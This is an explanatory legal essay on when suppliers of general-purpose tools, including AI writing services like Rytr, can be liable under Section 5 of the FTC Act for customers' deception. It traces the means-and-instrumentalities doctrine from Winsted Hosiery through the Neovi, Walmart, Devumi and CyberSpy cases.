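# Liability for supplying general-purpose tools that others use to deceive

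## Who can be liable when a customer deceives someone

A customer who uses a product to deceive someone is normally legally responsible, and sometimes the company that supplied the product is too. Since the 1920s, American courts have been working out when suppliers are liable, mostly under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces Section 5. General-purpose AI models have made the question harder because one model can do most kinds of writing, honest or not, and its supplier often cannot tell which text a customer will publish as true.

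The FTC's 2024 *Complaint* against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing service, describes a session in which the user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service drafted a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, though the user had supplied none of those details.

The person asking for a dog shampoo review might own a dog, have used the shampoo and want a first draft to correct. They might equally be the manufacturer, or someone the manufacturer pays by the review. The request is dual-use because its wording would be the same in each case, and the result could serve an honest user or a deceiver. Holyoak (2024), one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the Rytr case, described an honest user in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She imagined an owner who reads the draft's line about shedding,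 remembers that the dog has actually been shedding more, and rewrites the review accordingly.

### The parties

Up to five parties stand between the model and the sale.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the model | What the model can do; sometimes the text of the request | Training, refusals, terms of use, access |
| Deployer, which builds its own product on the model | What the product is for; account records; patterns across many requests | Features, advertising, limits on volume |
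| User | Whether the dog exists and whether the shampoo worked | The request, any edits, the decision to post |
| Platform that publishes the review | The posted text and the account behind it; rarely how the text came about | Whether the review stays up |
| Buyer | Only what appears on the page | Whether to buy |

One company can fill two of these roles, as when a provider sells its own chat product to the public. Only the user knows whether the review is true, and the user also makes the decisions that lead most directly to the deception. Holyoak stressed that Rytr's users chose the tone, whether a draft would be favourable, and whether to revise or post it. The companies know far less than the user about any single review, though they may know much more about thousands of reviews taken together.

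### Deceptive and unfair practices

In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) drew together the test for deception from earlier cases. To be deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it.

The shampoo review meets all of these requirements if someone posts it and the dog does not exist. Readers will believe that an owner tried the product and saw the dog shed less, and they have no particular reason to doubt it. Materiality is easy to show because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Calling the review an opinion does not help, because an opinion can deceive if the person giving it does not honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis.

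The FTC can show that a review was likely to mislead without having to find a buyer who was deceived. The three elements do not include the speaker's state of mind, but they do require something that can mislead a consumer. An unposted draft has not misled anyone, and it will not if the owner corrects it before posting.

In its 1983 statement, the FTC committed to look closely before bringing a deception case over an inexpensive, frequently bought product that consumers can easily judge, on the theory that the seller depends on repeat customers. Dog shampoo may well be such a product. But a reviewer who works for a fee has no repeat customers to lose, so the reasoning doesn't fit fake reviews well.

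An unfair practice, by contrast, need not involve a false statement. It is one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh. In a 1980 letter to two senators the FTC explained each part:

- Substantial injury usually means losing money. Trivial or merely speculative harm does not count, though a small harm to a large number of people can.
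- Consumers can reasonably avoid an injury only by steps that are practicable for them. Hiring an expert to test every product would prevent many bad purchases, at a price few people could pay.
- The weighing of benefits takes in the costs of the remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

An invented shampoo review costs each disappointed buyer little, but it could sell a great many bottles. Because the unfairness test depends on a practice's effects, the FTC can try to apply it to offering a tool, even when the supplier has told consumers nothing. The FTC charged Rytr on both grounds.

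### Whose violation it is

The user who posts the invented review faces direct liability, which is responsibility for one's own violation. The FTC warned of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation in letters to businesses about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, according to *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025), a note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

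A provider can also be directly liable if it misleads its own customers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can amount to deception. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the argument is based on the companies' own marketing, which presents their models as tools that give the best answer they can. The proposal concerns a provider's representations to the people who use its model, whereas in the shampoo case the provider has told the buyer nothing.

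One way to hold a supplier liable is through secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's violation. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, cited the version in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which a helper is liable if he knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement. Ferguson was the other commissioner to vote against the Rytr case and later became the FTC's chairman.

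The alternative is to treat the supply itself as the supplier's own violation. Under the FTC's means and instrumentalities doctrine, anyone who gives others the means to deceive the public can violate Section 5. Ferguson observed that the doctrine becomes less coherent on closer inspection. The FTC has described it as a form of direct liability, distinct from aiding and abetting (consciously taking part in another's wrong to help it succeed), but courts have sometimes described it as aiding and abetting. The distinction affects when the FTC can act, because secondary liability requires someone else to have deceived the public first. If supplying the tool is itself a violation, the FTC can at least argue for acting before any fake review appears.

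### What the supplier knew

Much of the law depends on the supplier's state of mind. A supplier has actual knowledge when it knows that a customer is breaking or will break the law. It has reason to know when it has facts that would lead a reasonable person to infer the violation. Lawyers also call this constructive knowledge, the term used in the FTC's December 2025 *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr settlement. Intent is a stricter standard because the supplier must want the violation to succeed.

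The shampoo request alone establishes none of these. If the user adds, "I make this shampoo and it has to sound like a customer," anyone at the company who reads that has actual knowledge, or something very close to it. If one account asks for three hundred five-star reviews of the same bottle, each in a different voice, most people who looked at the record would infer deception, even without an admission. A company that advertises its tool as a way to fill a product page with reviews from invented customers has given good evidence of its intent.

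Every provider of a general-purpose model, like every maker of printers, knows that some customers will misuse its product. One of the main disputes is whether that general knowledge should ever be enough to make a supplier liable. Ferguson thought it should not. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require that the supplier know, or have reason to know, that the person receiving it will use it to violate Section 5. The federal criminal law of aiding and abetting is stricter and requires a specific intent to facilitate the crime.

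### How the FTC brings a case, and why a settlement is not a precedent

The FTC has five commissioners at full strength. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note. The commissioners decide by majority vote whether to bring a case. To bring one, they need only have "reason to believe" that someone is violating or has violated the law, and think the case would serve the public interest.

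According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the Commission issues a complaint setting out its charges. A company that contests them gets a trial-type hearing before an administrative law judge, then an appeal to the full Commission, then review by a federal court of appeals. A company that prefers to settle signs a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission normally takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty.

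Such a consent order binds only the company that agreed to it. It is not a court precedent, because no judge has tested the facts or the legal theory. Once the FTC has ruled in a litigated case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. It typically proves that knowledge by showing that it sent them the ruling or a synopsis. A settlement does not allow it to seek penalties from other companies in this way. Settlements still influence those companies, however. Holyoak objected that the agency can use them to advance claims a court would be highly unlikely to accept, while businesses that follow the news change their conduct for fear of a similar case.

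The FTC reversed its decision on Rytr after its membership changed. Commissioners voted 3-2 to issue the complaint in September 2024, and a majority approved the final order that December. A year later, the only two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both voted to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. The statute allows this whenever the Commission believes the public interest requires it. No court ruled on the order or its withdrawal, so neither settles what Section 5 means.

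The president's influence over the Commission's membership has since grown. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6-3 that Congress may not require the president to have cause for removing FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). In November, President Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the agency, as a commissioner (Appel, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*, 2026). A later president could fairly quickly change the present Commission's reading of Section 5, which is a risk for any provider that relies on it.

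### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How a provider supplies the model also affects what it can know. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider controls, so the provider can screen each request before answering it, refuse it, keep a record or close the account. If a deployer operates between the provider and the user, the provider may see the request without knowing who typed it or what the deployer's product is for. Some providers also agree with business customers not to retain requests at all.

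The Rytr complaint illustrates what a hosted service's records can contain. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one who signed up with a business email address had generated thousands for a business of the same name. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew whether anyone had posted them. A company that hosts a writing tool can see the request and the draft, but usually can't see what the user does with the text after copying it. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" facts recorded in logs that no employee has opened. A "reason to know" standard seems to fit that situation better, though it still assumes that someone should have checked the logs.

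If a provider lets people download a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. After release, the provider cannot see or refuse their requests, and it cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. The provider therefore has to decide early what to train the model to do, which licence terms to attach, how to advertise it, and whether to release it at all. If another company downloads the weights and offers the model as an online service, that company receives the requests and can refuse them.

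A hosted provider that learns a customer is using its model to deceive people can stop serving that customer, and if it carries on, it does so knowingly. If the model's weights are already on the customer's machine, the provider learns too late to withhold them. A rule that considered only what the supplier could see would therefore favour companies that release weights or keep no logs over companies that watch for abuse.

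Suppose the shampoo's manufacturer posts the invented review and a buyer relies on it. The manufacturer has violated Section 5. The provider built the model, and its servers may have generated the draft. Which facts would make the provider of a useful tool liable for the deception too?

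## False wool labels and lottery punchboards: how the doctrine began

The oldest Section 5 ruling on this kind of liability is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922). Winsted sold knitted underwear to retailers across the United States in cartons with labels such as "Natural Merino", "Gray Wool" and "Australian Wool". None of the underwear was all wool, and some contained as little as ten per cent. The FTC ordered the company to stop using "merino", "wool" and "worsted" on such goods unless it also named the other fibre, as in "Wool and Cotton".

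Winsted sold only to retailers and wholesalers, and it argued that they knew what they were buying because the trade had understood "merino" for more than half a century to mean a mixture of wool and cotton. If a shopper was later misled, Winsted said, the cause was an ignorant salesman or a dishonest shopkeeper, and the company was not responsible for either. A federal court of appeals sided with the company. The court thought that conscientious manufacturers might prefer to avoid labels that could mislead, but that the FTC had no power to require them to do so.

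The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, in an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. The defence was only partly true, because the FTC had found that the labels misled some of the shops' own buyers and sales staff as well as a substantial part of the public. Brandeis also mainly blamed the labels' wording, which was literally false, and only secondarily retailers who lied.

Some retailers did know the truth, but Brandeis reasoned that their knowledge did not protect an honest manufacturer, who loses sales whenever a shopkeeper can use a false label to sell the cheaper goods as wool. He wrote that anyone who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" had long been a wrongdoer in the law of unfair competition. He cited, among other cases, Coca-Cola's suit against the maker of a rival syrup called Gay-Ola.

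Brandeis wrote in terms of competition because in 1922 Section 5 forbade only unfair methods of competition. Congress did not add unfair or deceptive practices until 1938. He therefore had to identify injured competitors, and he named the makers of all-wool underwear and the makers of mixed underwear who labelled it truthfully. Later courts applied his sentence to the deception of consumers.

The sentence is broader than the case required. Winsted had written the false words itself, so the Court did not have to consider a supplier whose product was truthful or blank. The government had argued that it did not need to prove an intention to deceive, but Brandeis did not address this argument. Justice James McReynolds dissented without giving reasons.

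When the FTC withdrew the Rytr order in 2025, it listed at least three situations in which the doctrine might apply: the supplier provides an inherently deceptive product, gives sellers deceptive marketing material, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will violate Section 5. Each grew out of older cases whose opinions are less clear-cut than the list.

### Punchboards

A punchboard is a board with rows of sealed holes, each holding a numbered slip. The customer punches out a slip, and the number determines the price or the prize. On one board from the Eighth Circuit's *Gellman v. FTC* (1961), numbers 1 to 15 were free, customers who drew 16 to 35 paid that many cents, and those who drew higher numbers paid 35 cents. Numbers ending in 0 or 5 also gave the customer a chance at a grand prize. Push cards worked much the same way.

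The FTC treated selling merchandise by lottery as an unfair practice, and it pursued the suppliers of the punchboards as well as the shops. It objected to the gambling, and customers generally knew they were playing a game of chance, so these cases have little to do with deception. The FTC relied on a public policy against lotteries, but since 1994 the statute has barred it from using public policy as the primary basis for calling a practice unfair. A court today might not find a violation by the shop, but the cases still matter for how they treated the shop's supplier.

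Peerless Products shipped punchboards from Chicago to customers in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most of the boards had nothing printed on them about winning numbers or prizes. Customers testified that they had easily adapted the boards and used them mainly to give away merchandise. Peerless had sometimes supplied printed legends for them to attach. Peerless objected that its customers had mostly added the prize legends themselves, and that someone could use the same boards to pay out cash. In *Peerless Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1960), Chief Judge Hastings rejected both defences because the evidence showed that the boards were "designed and used primarily" for merchandise lotteries.

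Lawyers now usually cite the punchboard cases for products with no honest use. Ferguson, for instance, described the boards as useful only for helping someone else commit a violation. That is stricter than the test in *Peerless*, where the boards did have another use. The FTC conceded that it had no authority over boards meant solely for cash prizes, and its order covered only devices "designed or intended" for distributing merchandise. Hastings looked at the boards' main purpose and main use, and a possible alternative use did not excuse the supplier. But that alternative was another form of gambling, so he did not have to decide how to treat a product that many people used for something plainly worthwhile.

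In *Gellman*, the evidence of purpose came from the sellers' catalogue and their customers. The partners in Gellman Brothers, a Minneapolis firm, had sold general merchandise for about forty years, with sales of more than $1.4 million in 1957. They kept no separate record of punchboard sales, but their catalogue, which had a print run of 40,000, gave punchboards two full pages and described two of the boards in evidence as "merchandise boards". Four customers were ready to testify that they had added a prize legend and given the winner the goods. The Eighth Circuit considered the facts the same as those in *Peerless*. The partners' varied and otherwise ordinary business did not protect them, since the FTC's case was about one product line and how they had advertised it.

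The wording of the FTC's orders varied in ways that would matter a great deal to a toolmaker. The order in *Gay Games v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953) covered lottery devices that, "due to their design, are suitable for use" in selling merchandise by chance. Suitability is a much looser standard than purpose. A word processor is suitable for writing fake reviews in roughly the way a blank punchboard is suitable for running a lottery.

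### False prices and pyramid schemes

The next group of cases is closer to *Winsted*, because the supplier provided a false statement. In the simplest version, the statement accompanies the goods. The Seventh Circuit's 1961 decision in *Clinton Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* concerned watches with fictitious price tags. The court followed *Winsted* and held that the trade's familiarity with such tags was no excuse.

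The Regina Corporation's false statement reached the public less directly. Regina made floor polishers and vacuum cleaners and gave retailers a list of suggested prices. Retailers printed the list price in newspaper advertisements next to their own lower price, which made the lower price look like a bargain. Regina knew that few shops charged the full list price.

Judge Kalodner (1963) upheld the FTC's order in *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*. He held Regina equally responsible with the retailer for advertisements it had helped to pay for. Even when Regina had paid nothing, he held, it had given the retailer the means of deceiving people. He took that rule from a decision of his own court, the Third Circuit (1952), about pen points marked as gold-plated.

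Kalodner added that the FTC did not have to prove an intention to deceive, and that it was enough that "deception is possible". Taken alone, that standard would cover almost any supplier. But Regina had supplied a misleading list price while knowing that shops rarely charged it, and the order was narrower than the opinion. It barred Regina from supplying list prices when it "knows or has reason to know" that they are higher than the usual retail price in the area. This condition concerns Regina's knowledge of its own figures. Neither the opinion nor the order required the FTC to show that Regina knew what a particular shop was planning.

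Regina also claimed a First Amendment right to say what it thought its products were worth. Kalodner answered that nobody has a constitutional right to distribute fictitious prices. Regina remained free to suggest prices that did not mislead anyone.

According to Ferguson, the classic modern example is the pyramid scheme. The organisers seldom talk to the public. They give false claims to recruits, who repeat them to the next people down, and the FTC has used the doctrine against the organisers. He also cited a limit from a 2021 appeals court ruling that supplying a statement for a customer to repeat cannot violate Section 5 unless the statement itself is deceptive.

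The FTC gave its own broad version of the rule in *Litton Industries* (1981), a case about microwave oven advertising. As Ferguson quotes it, anyone who supplies others with the means to deceive the public is "equally responsible for the resulting deception". That sentence, like the one in *Winsted*, does not mention what the supplier knew.

### A licence to use the Waltham name

The original Waltham Watch Company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, was a famous maker of watches and clocks. By the middle of 1957 it had stopped making either. A new company with the same name, based in Chicago, acquired the trademarks. In 1958 it licensed David Singer to sell imported German clocks as Waltham clocks, and a later agreement gave the company fifty cents per clock, with a minimum of $50,000 a year.

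Singer advertised for people who would pay to become local distributors. His advertisements promised the backing of a "famous 109-year firm", meaning the Massachusetts company, which had nothing to do with the clocks. Many people paid. Judge Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, called the advertisements cunningly devised to deceive.

The Chicago company pointed out that its licence required Singer to get written approval for every advertisement. Singer's wife testified that they had mailed drafts to Waltham and, when they heard nothing back, went ahead with the advertisements. Waltham's officers had also received many complaints. They cancelled the licence more than two months after the FTC filed its own complaint, when Singer was also behind on his royalties. Duffy held that the company could not "sit back and ignore the complaints" about its licensee, and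 he upheld the order against it.

In Ferguson's reading of *Waltham*, a neutral licence became a means of deception because the company knew of the fraud and let it continue. The facts fit that reading fairly well, but the legal reasoning supports it less. Duffy discussed the complaints while answering Waltham's two excuses, the approval clause and the cancellation. When he stated the law, he wrote that those who give others "the means by which they may mislead the public" violate Section 5 themselves, and he attached no condition about knowledge. One of the decisions he cited was against the Chicago Board Company, a punchboard maker.

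The licensed name on the dial could itself mislead a buyer, even if Singer had advertised honestly, because the Chicago company had never made a clock. To address this, the FTC's order barred the company from using the name, or letting anyone else use it, without a clear warning that the product did not come from the Massachusetts manufacturer.

*Waltham* is therefore good authority that a supplier is liable if it knows of the fraud, has the power to stop it and profits from each sale. It is weaker authority that the FTC must always prove knowledge. It also does not establish that a supplier with no control over the customer's advertising would be liable just because it knew of the fraud.

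### Shell's fuel additive

The commissioners argued about the doctrine in a case against Shell Oil, which the FTC settled in 1999 and 2000. Shell sold a chemical called VEKTRON to companies that mixed it into their own fuel treatments. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000), Shell's promotional material described a test in which an engine ran on treated gasoline for 5,000 miles and the vehicle then gained 32 feet, about two car lengths, while accelerating from 15 to 70 miles an hour.

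Two customers, Castrol and Blue Coral/Slick 50, put the 32-foot claim on their packaging. Their products contained different amounts of VEKTRON along with other chemicals. The makers of many such treatments claim that the treatments work on a single tank of fuel, or roughly 300 miles of driving. Each company had paid Shell to test its own products. In Swindle's view, neither test found a significant improvement.

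The FTC's complaint was about what Shell had told these companies. It alleged that Shell's promotional material was deceptive and that Shell had misrepresented test data to its customers, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal.

In *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000), the majority stressed that Shell had actively encouraged its customers to repeat the claims and had helped them do it. They found the resemblance between Shell's materials and the customers' "quite striking". It did not matter to them that the customers were large companies with their own experts. Shell had told customers to make their own assessment of the product, but the majority did not think it had used a clear or conspicuous disclaimer.

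The majority then stated the rule that a supplier that passes on a false claim is liable if it did so "with knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". They called this well settled law and cited *Regina*. But the formula does not appear in Kalodner's opinion, which has the remark about possible deception and, separately, an order with a "reason to know" clause about prices. The majority seem to have merged the two. No court reviewed the result, because Shell settled.

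That formula applies to a supplier that has already passed on something false. A low standard for the supplier's state of mind makes sense there, because a company that puts out a false claim can hardly complain about being held liable if it had reason to expect that the claim might fool someone. The same standard works badly for a neutral product, since every supplier of one can expect some misuse. When Ferguson cited the formula in 2024 to show that the law requires knowledge, he was arguing about a product with lawful uses, and he meant knowledge about the particular customer.

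Swindle would have cleared Shell altogether. He agreed that a supplier can be liable for a false claim it never makes directly to consumers if it knew or should have known that the claim would reach them. Otherwise a company could escape liability by speaking through middlemen. But in his view the claim has to be the supplier's own, passed on by the middleman. Castrol, as he saw it, had received its own test results, decided what to claim and written its own advertising. The FTC did not allege that Shell had approved or paid for the advertisements, whereas Regina had sometimes shared the cost of advertising and Waltham had a right to approve it.

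He found the packaging a much closer question, since the 32-foot figure almost certainly came from Shell's test. But Shell had told customers not to rely on that test, and that decided the question for him. He worried about what the FTC might do next to ingredient suppliers and testing laboratories, whose work also ends up in other companies' advertising.

I find the majority stronger on the packaging and Swindle stronger on the law.

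### Whose wrong is it?

The disagreement in *Shell* comes from the older confusion over direct and secondary liability. The FTC has taken both positions. Ferguson notes that it told a Senate committee in 2008 that the doctrine was an alternative theory for reaching "secondary actors", but called the doctrine direct liability in a 2024 rulemaking.

The courts were no more consistent. Ferguson lists several that described punchboard makers as aiders and abettors, including the Fourth Circuit in *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952). In *Deer v. FTC* (1945), the Second Circuit wrote that it was enough for suppliers of bingo equipment to have "aided and abetted" the games, even if they had not taken part in them.

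Each description suits some of the facts. Winsted and Regina put false words into circulation, so it is natural to say they did the deceiving. A company that sells a blank punchboard has stated nothing, and the lottery begins only when a shopkeeper sets up the board. Swindle tried to fit the punchboard cases into his theory by treating the boards as misleading items that passed to consumers. His theory doesn't fit *Peerless*, where most of the boards had no legend and the wrong was gambling.

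The choice changes what the FTC has to prove:

| Reading of the doctrine | Must the supplier have made a false statement? | What must it know? | Must the customer have broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct liability for the supplier's own claim, as Swindle argued | Yes | That the claim would reach buyers, or facts from which it should have known | Not necessarily; the claim must be likely to mislead |
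| Direct liability for supplying the means, as the wording of *Waltham* and *Litton* suggests | No | The wording sets no requirement | Not on the wording of *Waltham*, which covers means that "may" mislead |
| Aiding and abetting, on the elements Swindle listed | No | Actual knowledge of the wrong and of its own part in it | Yes |

The middle reading is the most useful to the FTC and the hardest to contain. It requires neither a false statement nor knowledge, so the nature of the product is its only limit. Its reach therefore depends largely on whether "designed and used primarily" means what it meant in *Peerless*.

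Aiding and abetting may be the one theory the FTC cannot use against a company that sells a neutral tool to a customer it knows to be a fraud, though it seems the most natural description of that conduct. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs could not sue aiders and abettors under the main federal provision against securities fraud, because its text did not cover them. Swindle thought the decision might well bar the FTC from bringing aiding-and-abetting cases under Section 5. The FTC therefore has a strong reason to call the doctrine direct liability, but in Swindle's view it must then identify a false statement that the supplier made.

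That is awkward to apply to a writing tool, because the supplier's system produces the words, as Regina produced its price list, but the supplier has not told anyone that they are true. Holyoak argued in the Rytr case that any misrepresentation in a posted review would be the user's.

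## A check-printing website and a seller of fake followers: the doctrine online

The FTC can charge a supplier with an unfair practice without identifying a false statement that the supplier made. It brought this charge against the operators of a website that printed checks for strangers, and it won without a trial. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote the appeal opinion, *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), for the Ninth Circuit, and it is binding precedent in the western states that this federal appeals court covers.

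### Checks on other people's accounts

Neovi ran Qchex.com from 2000 to 2006. A new user gave a name and an email address, clicked on a link, and entered the routing and account numbers of a bank account. The user could then order a check on that account by entering a payee, an amount and an address, and could have it sent by mail or email. Employees of a related company printed and mailed the paper checks. A payee who was sent a check by email registered with the site and printed it with special ink and paper. The checks met US banking regulations and needed no signature.

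For most of those years, Qchex did not ask users to prove that they controlled the bank account they named. Account numbers are fairly easy to get, so a thief could order checks drawn on someone else's account. Qchex eventually froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Their holders had supplied over 37,350 bank account numbers and ordered nearly 155,000 checks. The face value of those checks was more than $402.75 million, over half the total for all checks drawn through the site. Nobody established how much the victims lost.

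Some victims lost money without having their bank details stolen. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex check after a man she had met online told her that an acquaintance who owed him money would send her a gift. When she protested that it was too much, he suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend who had lost his luggage in Nigeria. The check was worthless, and she had to cover the $3,000 and the bank's fees.

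Consumers, banks and law enforcement agencies sent Qchex hundreds of letters and made thousands of calls about unauthorised checks. Fraudsters had drawn on the accounts of Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC.

Qchex tried to reduce the fraud. It blocked some internet addresses, froze suspicious accounts and printed a warning on its checks that it could not verify them. In 2005 it began depositing between three and twenty cents in a new user's bank account and asking the user how much had arrived. But it tested only one bank account per user, so a thief with a genuine account could pass and then add other people's. The test did not apply to emailed checks. It ended in April 2006, when the payment processor that made the deposits cancelled its contract with Qchex.

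### What made Qchex liable, and what a text generator shares

Qchex argued that only its users created checks, because nothing happened until they typed something in. McKeown replied that by this reasoning a publishing house does not create books, since it cannot print any without an author. The users could not have made the checks without the software either, so the argument absurdly implied that nobody had made them. In her view, a single violation can have more than one perpetrator.

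The company's own part in making and sending the checks was central to the decision. McKeown wrote that Qchex "caused harm through its own deeds" and that its liability did not depend on the fraudsters' acts. She expressly declined to decide whether Section 5 covers aiding and abetting.

Like Qchex, a text generator creates a document that can be used to deceive. It arguably contributes more to the content, because Qchex's users had to supply every name and number, while someone who asks for a shampoo review may supply almost nothing. But Qchex also mailed the finished check, which looked genuine, to a person who would take it to a bank. A text generator normally returns a draft to the user, who can correct it, discard it or post it. That difference disappears if the model works as an agent and posts the review itself.

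McKeown also relied on foreseeability, holding that a company can be liable for contributing to someone else's scheme if the injury was a predictable consequence of what the company did. Qchex's president had testified that the company expected fraudulent use from the beginning. She cited *Winsted* and *Regina* for this rule, although the suppliers in both cases had made false statements themselves.

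Every provider of a writing model could give the same testimony as Qchex's president, so predictability alone can hardly be the test. Qchex stood out because more than half the money came from accounts that it later froze. Fake reviews probably make up a much smaller share of what people write with a general-purpose model, though they could make up a large share of the output of a feature that only produces reviews.

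McKeown said that the FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm. In any case, the complaints had given Qchex reason to believe that users were drawing a vast number of checks on accounts they had no right to use. A provider of a text generator gets far fewer such warnings. A bank can trace a bad check to the company that printed it, but a shopper misled by a review cannot tell which tool generated it, or whether any tool did. The provider of a hosted model would have to find evidence of deception in its own records.

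The inadequate verification is the hardest part of the case to apply to a provider whose tool writes reviews. Qchex could have tested a user's control of an account with a deposit of a few cents, and the injunction that McKeown upheld barred it from creating or delivering checks without specified verification. A deposit can't show the provider of a review tool whether the dog exists. The provider can limit how many reviews one account generates, or ask the user for facts before the tool writes anything, but a determined liar will get past both measures.

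The unfairness test also required the court to consider benefits, and Qchex had little evidence of any. The FTC's expert, a law professor, said all large banks provided the same services more cheaply and more securely. Qchex answered with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the trial court dismissed as uncorroborated and self-serving. The provider of a general writing model would have much more evidence of benefits. *Neovi* is therefore a weak guide to how a court would decide a case against such a provider, even though McKeown's account of causation is broad enough to cover that provider.

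The court ordered Qchex to give up its total revenue of $535,358, with no deduction for the cost of running the site. Qchex argued too late that the statute did not authorise such an award. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in another case that the provision the FTC had used does not allow the agency to recover money this way.

### Companies that move money

Six weeks after deciding *Neovi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against InterBill, a payment processor, in a short unpublished ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010). The unfair practice was processing debits while "knowing or consciously avoiding knowing" that the account holders had not authorised them. Banks were reversing InterBill's transactions at 10 to 20 times the rate normally permitted.

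The FTC later used the theory against Walmart, a much larger company with a plainly useful service. Customers could send cash through its stores, where it acted as an agent for firms such as MoneyGram and Western Union, and telephone fraudsters persuaded many victims to do so. Judge Manish Shah set out the FTC's allegations in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). Between 2013 and 2018 the transfer companies received at least 226,679 complaints about fraudulent transfers sent or collected at Walmart, involving more than $197 million. They told Walmart that at certain stores a quarter, half or three quarters of the transfer activity was fraudulent. In 2015 Walmart instructed employees to pay out the money even if they suspected the person collecting it, and to report it afterwards.

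Shah let the unfairness claim go ahead. Walmart complained that the FTC was in effect telling it to "do better", and Shah agreed that this would not be meaningful guidance. But he thought the statute's balancing test, together with *Neovi* and *Wells*, had given the company fair notice. At that stage Walmart had not contested causation, injury or the weighing of benefits, so the ruling adds little on the points a software company would most want to dispute.

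Shah dismissed a separate claim under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits substantially assisting fraudulent telemarketers. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary, *Federal Trade Commission v. Walmart Inc*, that claim failed because Walmart did not know that particular transfers were fraudulent. That lack of knowledge did not defeat the unfairness claim. The choice of legal theory may therefore decide the case for a company that sees suspicious patterns across thousands of transactions but cannot identify the dishonest ones.

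No appeals court ruled on Shah's view. Walmart appealed after he again let part of the case proceed in 2024, but a $10 million settlement in June 2025 ended the appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Walmart to Pay $10M to Settle FTC Lawsuit Over Money Transfer Fraud* (2025). The FTC set aside the Rytr order only six months later, so its change of mind about a writing tool does not seem to extend to companies that handle the stolen money.

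The unfairness count against Rytr had much weaker support than the case against Walmart. Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC did not allege that anyone had used the reviews to mislead consumers. Holyoak objected that the majority had shown no injury and had not weighed the tool's benefits.

### Followers with no honest use

In the other online cases, the FTC relied on the means and instrumentalities doctrine. Devumi sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes on social media. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019), the FTC counted more than 58,000 purchases of Twitter followers. The buyers included actors, athletes, law firm partners and investment professionals. Devumi also made more than 32,000 sales of YouTube views, some to musicians who wanted a song to look popular. Devumi or its parent company paid Devumi's owner, German Calas, $2.5 million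 between 2014 and 2018.

The complaint's single count charged Devumi with providing its customers with the means to deceive. The FTC did not identify a client or investor whom a buyer had misled, or discuss what Devumi knew about each customer. It had little need to do either, because a fake follower is worth buying only if other people think it is real, so the seller can tell from the sale itself what the buyer wants.

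Devumi settled, and the proposed order banned it from the business, so no judge had to rule on the theory. Liability is still easier to justify here than in the other cases. The product had no honest use, and the false follower count appeared on the customer's public page as soon as Devumi filled the order. A company that sold finished reviews and posted them from invented accounts would be in much the same position. A company that supplies draft reviews is in a different position because some of its customers have bought the product they are reviewing and can use the drafts honestly.

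### Monitoring software and the way its seller advertised it

CyberSpy, a Florida company, sold RemoteSpy, a program that recorded everything typed on a computer. The program had honest uses, but CyberSpy advertised it as a "100% undetectable" way to spy on anyone and gave customers detailed advice on disguising it so that the victim would install it unknowingly. The FTC sued in 2008, alleging among other things that CyberSpy had provided the means and instrumentalities for deception.

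CyberSpy aimed its advertising and instructions for RemoteSpy at secret installation on other people's computers. "In light of these marketing efforts", a federal judge wrote in the *Preliminary Injunctive Order* (2008), the software's potential for abuse far outweighed the possibility of benign use. The judge accepted that RemoteSpy might well have legitimate uses, such as a parent's monitoring of a child's computer, and that a buyer might sometimes need to install it remotely, but did not treat lawful uses as a complete defence for a company that marketed the software for unlawful ones. The ruling was provisional and decided only that the FTC was likely to win.

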